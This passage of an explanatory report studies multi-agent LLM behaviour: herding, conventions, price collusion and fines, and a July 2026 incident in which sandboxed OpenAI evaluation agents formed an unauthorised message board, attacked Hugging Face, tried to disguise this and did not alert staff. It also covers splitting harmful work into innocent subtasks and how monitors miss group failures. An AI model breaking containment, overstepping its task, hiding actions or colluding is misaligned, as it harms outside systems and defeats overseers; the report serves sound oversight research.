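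A much larger experiment found herding even when popular songs weren't listed first. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, a well-known study of how people choose unfamiliar songs, using 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents saw no information about earlier choices. Others saw how many recommendations each song had, with the titles either in random order or sorted by popularity.

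Visible counts caused herding in all 13 models even when the list was in random order. Most of the models showed little preference for any position in the list. So if agents herd on a real platform, the cause could be the ranking, the counts or both. Shuffling the list would stop herding caused by the ranking but not by the counts.

In the same experiment, changing the agents by choosing a different kind of model made more difference than changing the protocol by shuffling the list, though the comparison is rough. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far a group's recommendations diverged from those of agents that chose independently. Sorting the list by popularity instead of shuffling it increased this divergence in 12 of the 13 models, by 65% on average. Models that do not reason before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models when the list was shuffled, and 3.2 times as far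 when it was sorted.

Hiding the counts removes this influence but prevents agents from learning from each other's judgments. A milder change, letting each agent assess 12 songs instead of four, also reduced herding. Stronger models herded less too, but using them is only a partial remedy. Popularity among language models did not consistently move closer to independent preferences over time, whereas in the original study with people it did in 15 of 16 groups.

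Position clearly matters in some settings, though. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 posts and tried to increase their engagement with verified news:

| Change to the feed | News as a share of all actions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added at random positions | 7.6% |
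| Four news posts added at random positions | 12.0% |
| Two news posts, shown as if celebrities had posted them | 15.0% |
| Two news posts, placed first and third | 40.8% |

Moving two posts to the top worked far better than doubling the number of posts. But all the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, one of only two models in which Hashemi and colleagues found even a modest preference for titles near the top. An operator using another model should measure how position affects that model's choices before relying on this result.

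### Overturning a convention

Adding a few stubborn agents changes a group's composition, and how well this works depends on what the group already favors. The experiments in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* began with naming games in which groups of 24 agents chose among ten letters. No agent or program coordinated the choices, yet every group settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

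The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one of two letters and added agents that always used the other. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to overturn the convention. The "favored" letter is the one that groups of that model more often settled on by themselves.

| Model | Group size | To overturn the favored letter | To overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
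| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favored letter without any intervention. Overturning the favored letter in Llama 2 groups took two thirds of the agents, a majority, whereas experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%. The differences between models are approximate because the Llama 3 groups were larger, had shorter memories and completed three runs per test instead of ten.

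In the Flag Game, patching a fixed share of agents had less effect in larger groups, but the patched agents could still switch. Committed agents never switch, so they keep promoting the same convention until the others adopt it. An operator could use them to replace a harmful convention, and an attacker could use them to install one. Passaro and colleagues' results showed that either would need far fewer committed agents if those agents were well connected.

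Training agents to have no initial preference would not be enough to prevent bias in a group. Llama 3.1 agents started neutral between the two letters, yet all 40 of their groups settled on the same one. Instruction training does not seem to cause the bias. A version of the model without it was neutral between two random strings at first, but chose one of them 63% of the time after a single round of experience.

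### Prohibitions and fines

Market experiments provide the most direct comparison between instructing agents and changing their incentives. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci and colleagues cite one by an overlapping team (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decided how much of each of two products to make. A product's price fell as the firms made more of it. Firms can collude in this game without communicating by dividing the market, so that each makes a different product.

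The researchers ran three conditions 90 times each. In the first, the prompt instructed the firms only to maximize their long-run profit. In the second, it also prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned the firms that they might be monitored. In the third, a program checked their output for signs of collusion. It issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and occasionally suspended a firm. Firms could regain good standing by changing their behavior. The collusion score runs from 0 to 4, depending on how far specialization and market concentration exceed the competitive level.

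| Result | No rules | Prohibition in the prompt | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average score, two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average score, two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |

The prohibition made little difference overall, because it helped with some models and backfired with others. The enforced rules reduced the score for all six pairings of models, mainly through repeated correction. The program issued 427 fines and acted in 81 of the 90 runs.

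Two features of the design make the effect harder to interpret. First, the score measures the same things that triggered the fines, so it shows that firms avoided the behavior that was fined, but not necessarily that customers paid less. Total profit fell by 16%, but the fines themselves may account for some of that drop. Second, the enforced rules came with better instructions, because the firms read a notice every round that advised them to diversify across products. A condition with the notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the notices from that of the fines.

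A smaller study, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), partly fills this gap. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with seven runs per condition. On Garra's index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge. In the prompt, Garra either warned the agents not to undermine profitability or told them that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales.

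| Intervention | Prompt about profitability | Prompt about undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Penalties deducted from profits | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| A third seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

With the prompt about profitability, penalties again worked better than a warning. The agents did not know the formula for the penalties and saw only their reduced profits, so penalties can work without accompanying advice. But changing one instruction (first row) lowered the index from 0.57 to −0.17, more than the penalties did, so a prompt that suggests a competitive strategy may work where a warning does not.

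Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found a clearer exception. In their pricing game, a simple instruction to avoid collusion pushed the prices of GPT-5-mini agents below the competitive level. But in the two-product game, firms run by the same model colluded more after reading a prohibition. One possible reason for the difference is that a firm setting prices can comply by charging less. In the two-product game, the prohibition also told each firm to maximize its own profit, and each could make one product more cheaply than the other. A prompt that works in one market may therefore backfire in another.

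### Changing the mix of sellers

Keppo and colleagues also tested whether differences between sellers disrupt collusion. Their main experiments used a small open reasoning model, with ten runs per condition:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one that maximizes immediate profit | 10% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 7% |
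| One patient agent, one simpler learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| Two patient agents, one running a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals, information or type of algorithm weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one learned to follow it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues likewise found that pairing models from different companies did not reliably reduce collusion. A regulator who judged competition by the number of model brands in a market could therefore overestimate it.

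The effect of adding a seller can also depend on how that seller behaves. Prices rose when Keppo and colleagues added a third patient agent, which could recognize and match a high price. Garra's third seller chose prices at random, so the other two could not coordinate with it and prices fell. Keppo and colleagues saw a similar failure of coordination with the simpler learning algorithm, which did not respond to the language model's attempts to keep prices stable.

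### When new rules only move the problem

Rules have an advantage over instructions when harmful behavior is profitable. A firm may lose profit if its agent obeys a prohibition, so it has a reason to delete the prohibition. Keppo and colleagues note that regulators may be unable to check whether it has done so. A fine changes the payoff for every firm, whichever model it uses. Rules are also the better choice when an operator controls a platform but not the agents on it.

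Changing the agents is more promising when one operator controls them all and nobody gains from the unwanted behavior, as when agents follow a misleading recommendation count or defer to a mistaken senior doctor in the medical chain. The operator still has to check whether the group's results improve, because Riedl's prompts changed how agents coordinated in the number game without making them significantly more successful.

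Fines deter collusion only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write this as *p* × *S* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the probability of a penalty, *S* is the expected loss if one is imposed, and Δπ is that extra profit. If dividing the market earns a firm an extra $500 and the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty has to cost at least $2,000. If the firm learns to hide its collusion well enough to halve that chance, the minimum penalty doubles to $4,000.

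Firms can also change their behavior just enough to satisfy the rule. One requirement for relief from fines was a concentration index of at most 0.65. The index adds the squares of the two firms' market shares, so each firm could keep 77% of the market for the product it specializes in and still meet the requirement. A separate check on specialization makes this harder, but firms can still stay just below any fixed threshold. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game such limits and propose testing the rules against agents that try.

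News feeds have the same weakness. Shuffling the order stops an attacker from buying the top position, but if the agents follow visible counts, the attacker can buy fake likes instead.

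## What should overseers test and watch?

People can adjust a group's prompts, members and rules only if they know the group exists. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI formed a group that nobody had set up. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared service for installing software. Many of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

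### Twelve hundred agents and a false belief

Researchers from two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents on the main message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said the figure of 700 was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

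The agents divided the work among themselves. Some looked for weaknesses or login details, while others built shared tools or organized communication. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Other agents passed its assignments on, so 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances on the test but would give the others useful information. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

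The agents made much of this effort because they misunderstood how they were graded. To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a secret string of text, and within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the string for any task. They could have submitted the string, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how they had obtained it. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the grader would check this, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked. Some also tried to disguise what they had done.

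The agents repeated this false belief on the message board, but their posts don't show how far it spread from one agent to another, because copies of one model that read the same paper may draw the same wrong conclusion independently.

### What tests of one agent could have shown

Testing a single agent could have revealed some of this behavior. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were also more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to reason. A tester could have given one agent an impossible task and plenty of time, and watched whether it looked for a way out of its sandbox.

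OpenAI built a test of this kind after the incident and found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in its products. A reassuring result from the product setting would therefore not have applied to the research setting, where the agents had neither.

Testers could also have shown a single agent an invented message board, much as Flint and colleagues showed models invented memories in the naming game. One agent hesitated because the attack was outside its task, then continued when another agent posted "GO", a message that a tester could have written. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Some agents refused to take part, but a response this common would probably have appeared in a handful of tests.

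Inventing the right board would have been much harder, because its messages depended on what hundreds of agents had discovered, including previously unknown software weaknesses. Single-agent tests can measure how an agent responds to a given message, but testers still have to anticipate which messages a group will produce.

### How safe agents can form an unsafe group

A behavior that is rare in individual agents can become likely in a large group. Suppose one agent in 10,000 starts an unauthorized message board. A test of 100 separate agents has about a 1% chance of revealing this, but among 20,000 agents the chance that at least one does it is 86%. That one agent can then influence any others that can read the board.

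A group of agents can do harm even when each member's part looks harmless. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson describes a spying campaign in which hackers used Anthropic's model Claude to split the work into innocent-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents carried out. An agent that reliably refuses harmful requests provides little protection here, because it never receives a request it can recognize as harmful.

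Adding agents to check one another may not help much. Three reviewers that each miss an error 10% of the time will all miss it only 0.1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but they can all miss it 10% of the time if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) calls such shared failures monoculture collapse and lists it among six ways a group can fail even when one organization controls all its agents.

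Groups are not always more dangerous than their members. Will Anderson cites an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents that produced the same amount of text. But overseers have to recheck a single agent's safety results in the group, and a group's results at other sizes. In the naming game, for example, the winning word could change at six agents.

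Team size also affects the equipment that agents share. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes Anthropic's attempts to run a team on one machine. At about 100 agents, more than half the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Tests with ten agents might not have revealed this problem.

### The price of testing whole groups

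If a run of the whole group has probability *p* of ending in a particular failure, the chance of seeing no such failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if 300 runs produce no failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For a group of 1,000 agents, those 300 group runs amount to 300,000 agent runs. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 group runs without a failure, or three million agent runs.

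Because agents in a group influence one another, a run of 1,000 agents counts as one trial of the group, and testers can't save money by treating each agent as a separate trial. If that run succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the group's failure rate is still 95%.

Anthropic's team of agents gives an idea of the cost. One lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours and wrote about 2 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, so a customer would pay about $80,000 for the output of one such run. Three hundred runs would cost $24 million, plus the cost of the text the agents read, and would take almost a year if they ran one after another.

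Reading the results could cost more than producing them. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in computing credits to study roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. At that rate, studying 300,000 transcripts would cost over $90 million. An automatic check for one known kind of failure would be far cheaper, but it would miss failures that testers hadn't thought to look for.

Shorter runs save money but may end too soon. The attack on Hugging Face began more than two days after the main message board appeared, so a one-day test of the same group would have missed it.

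### When smaller tests are enough

Small tests combined with a population model can replace full-scale runs when the outcome depends on the average behavior of many agents. In the simplified naming game, the winner in a large group depends on the difference between the two switching probabilities, which is 0.2. A tester who samples each response 200 times can estimate this difference with a standard error of about 0.05. Those 400 model calls are enough to predict that a well-mixed group of a million agents will settle on B.

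If a single agent can start the failure, testing agents individually saves no runs over testing the whole group. To keep the risk below 1% in a group of 1,000, each agent's chance of starting the failure must be below about 1 in 100,000. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 single-agent tests without a failure, the same number of agent runs as testing the whole group 300 times.

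Testers can reduce this number by concentrating on risky situations. Suppose agents start message boards mostly on unsolved tasks, in the same proportion as they discussed such tasks in July. Testing only those tasks would then produce about four times as many cases per run. Testers can also skip the rare first step by planting a message board in a closed environment and measuring how many agents join. This shows what is likely to happen once a board appears, though not how often boards appear.

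A population model also needs the right interaction protocol. In the naming game, researchers controlled who met whom and what each agent remembered. In July, the intended protocol had no communication, so a model based on it would have predicted 1,200 unrelated runs. But the agents added their own rules as they went along, including personal mailboxes, vetoes and digital signatures.

Before relying on a population model, testers should therefore use it to predict the behavior of larger groups than those used to build it. They might fit it to groups of 10 and 30 agents, predict the results for groups of 100, and then run a few groups of that size. A wrong prediction would be a reason not to extrapolate to 1,000. A correct one would support extrapolation only if the larger group has the same kinds of connections and tasks, and if no agent has much more influence than any agent in the tests.

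### Signals from the whole group

Tests before deployment will miss some failures, so overseers also need signals that they can follow while a group is running. The July incident shows how several of these might have looked:

| Signal | In the July incident | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The share of active agents in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% | Agents also converge on correct answers, and the rise may come too late |
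| Concentration of communication | One coordinator sent about 10% of assignments | Many groups have a leader by design |
| Unplanned channels | Agents meant to be isolated exchanged messages | Agents may move to a channel that nobody is watching |
| Synergy | No reported measurement | Estimates need a lot of data, and agents that merely agree can show none |

Unplanned channels were the clearest warning, because any message between agents that are supposed to be isolated breaks the protocol. The other signals need a baseline. In Anthropic's team, for example, the lead was supposed to assign work to 999 helpers, so it was normal for communication to be concentrated around the lead.

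But a clear warning helps only if someone acts on it. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity at OpenAI. Staff traced it to agents using an earlier message board but decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week after the breach, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company now expects staff to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

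Such rules are hard to keep if most alerts are false. Suppose one group in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful groups and 1% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 groups, it will flag 9 of the 10 harmful groups and about 100 harmless ones, so only about one alert in twelve is real. Synergy measures can produce many false alerts even within one group. A set of 1,200 agents has 719,400 pairs, and a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 36,000 of them by chance. Testing the group as a whole avoids this, but very few of Riedl's groups gave significant results individually.

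A badly chosen macro variable can also hide the problem. OpenAI later measured how often agents communicated without permission during one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident. Serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply, but an overseer who watched only the overall rate would have missed the increase because that rate stayed roughly constant.

The coordinator's activity could have misled overseers in a similar way. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% on July 11, the day the attack took off, because other coordinators had become more active. The most prominent agent's falling share did not mean the group was becoming less organized.

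Averages are worst at revealing a single decisive agent. One agent among 1,200 changes the average of a yes-or-no measure by less than 0.1 percentage points. Yet one agent found working login details for Hugging Face and, a day later, a way to obtain private data from its servers. After another agent confirmed that the method worked, hundreds of agents changed what they were working on.

### Reading both levels

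Overseers could instead read what individual agents write. OpenAI has monitors that examine a model's *chain of thought*, the text it produces while reasoning, but they were not running on these evaluations. According to the company, its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. If so, overseers could have caught this group without any group-level measure. But the company made this estimate after studying the incident, and a monitor may do worse on a failure its designers have not seen.

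Reading agents one at a time can also miss a harmful plan that is split into harmless parts. To catch it, overseers have to put the parts together, which requires knowing which agents exchanged work.

Sampling shows why both levels are useful. If 5% of the agents in a group mention a forbidden plan, an overseer who reads 60 randomly chosen transcripts has a 95% chance of finding at least one that mentions it, however large the group is. But if one agent among 1,200 makes the decisive discovery, the same sample has only a 5% chance of including it. An overseer could use a record of which messages other agents reused to find that agent, then read its transcript to see whether it had found a legitimate solution or a way to break in.

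Wijk and colleagues combined the levels by classifying messages across the whole board to see when the group's activity changed, then tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They relied heavily on AI agents for this, and those agents made errors and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were examining. The analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Will Anderson recommends using monitors from a different model family than the agents they watch, since copies of one model may fail together.

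Overseers cannot count on agents to report what their group is doing. Only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

### What counts as the unit of assessment?

Companies still mostly assess models one at a time. When they release a model, they publish a *system card* describing its abilities and risks. Will Anderson found in August 2026 that these documents contained almost no tests of groups, apart from a simulated market and some basic tests for one Anthropic model. Shen, Zhu and colleagues say that most safety research has also studied one agent at a time. They warn that agents trained to behave well may still complete unethical or illegal tasks as a group.

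Anthropic reports that it contained and monitored its 1,000-agent team as a whole. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access, and the agents shared work through a database and a common store of files. One program checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another later reviewed all of the team's actions. These measures limit what a group can do even if nobody predicted its behavior, but estimating how often such a group would fail would take many more runs.

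Reid and colleagues likewise treat the group as the unit of analysis. They recommend starting with simulations and gradually exposing the group to situations where mistakes have larger consequences. However, they cover only groups whose agents all belong to one organization. Agents from different companies may meet in a market that no single company can test or monitor as a whole. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), interactions between agents could come to outnumber those that involve people, so such markets could become common.

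The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks also covers such mixed groups. Will Anderson quotes its warning about dangerous abilities or goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual". This is claim (a) from the opening section, that no member has the property.

The main laws on advanced AI are written largely in terms of models. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the serious harm a frontier model could contribute to, and New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate those models. These rules can cover harm that many copies of a model cause together, but they do not explicitly require developers to test groups of agents. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes somewhat further by listing collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies developers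 should consider.

A rule requiring group tests might still have missed the July group, because it was formally a set of separate evaluations. Overseers would have had to start from the infrastructure and list every service where one agent could leave something that another could read. They could then treat all agents with access to the same service as a possible group, whether or not anyone intended them to communicate.
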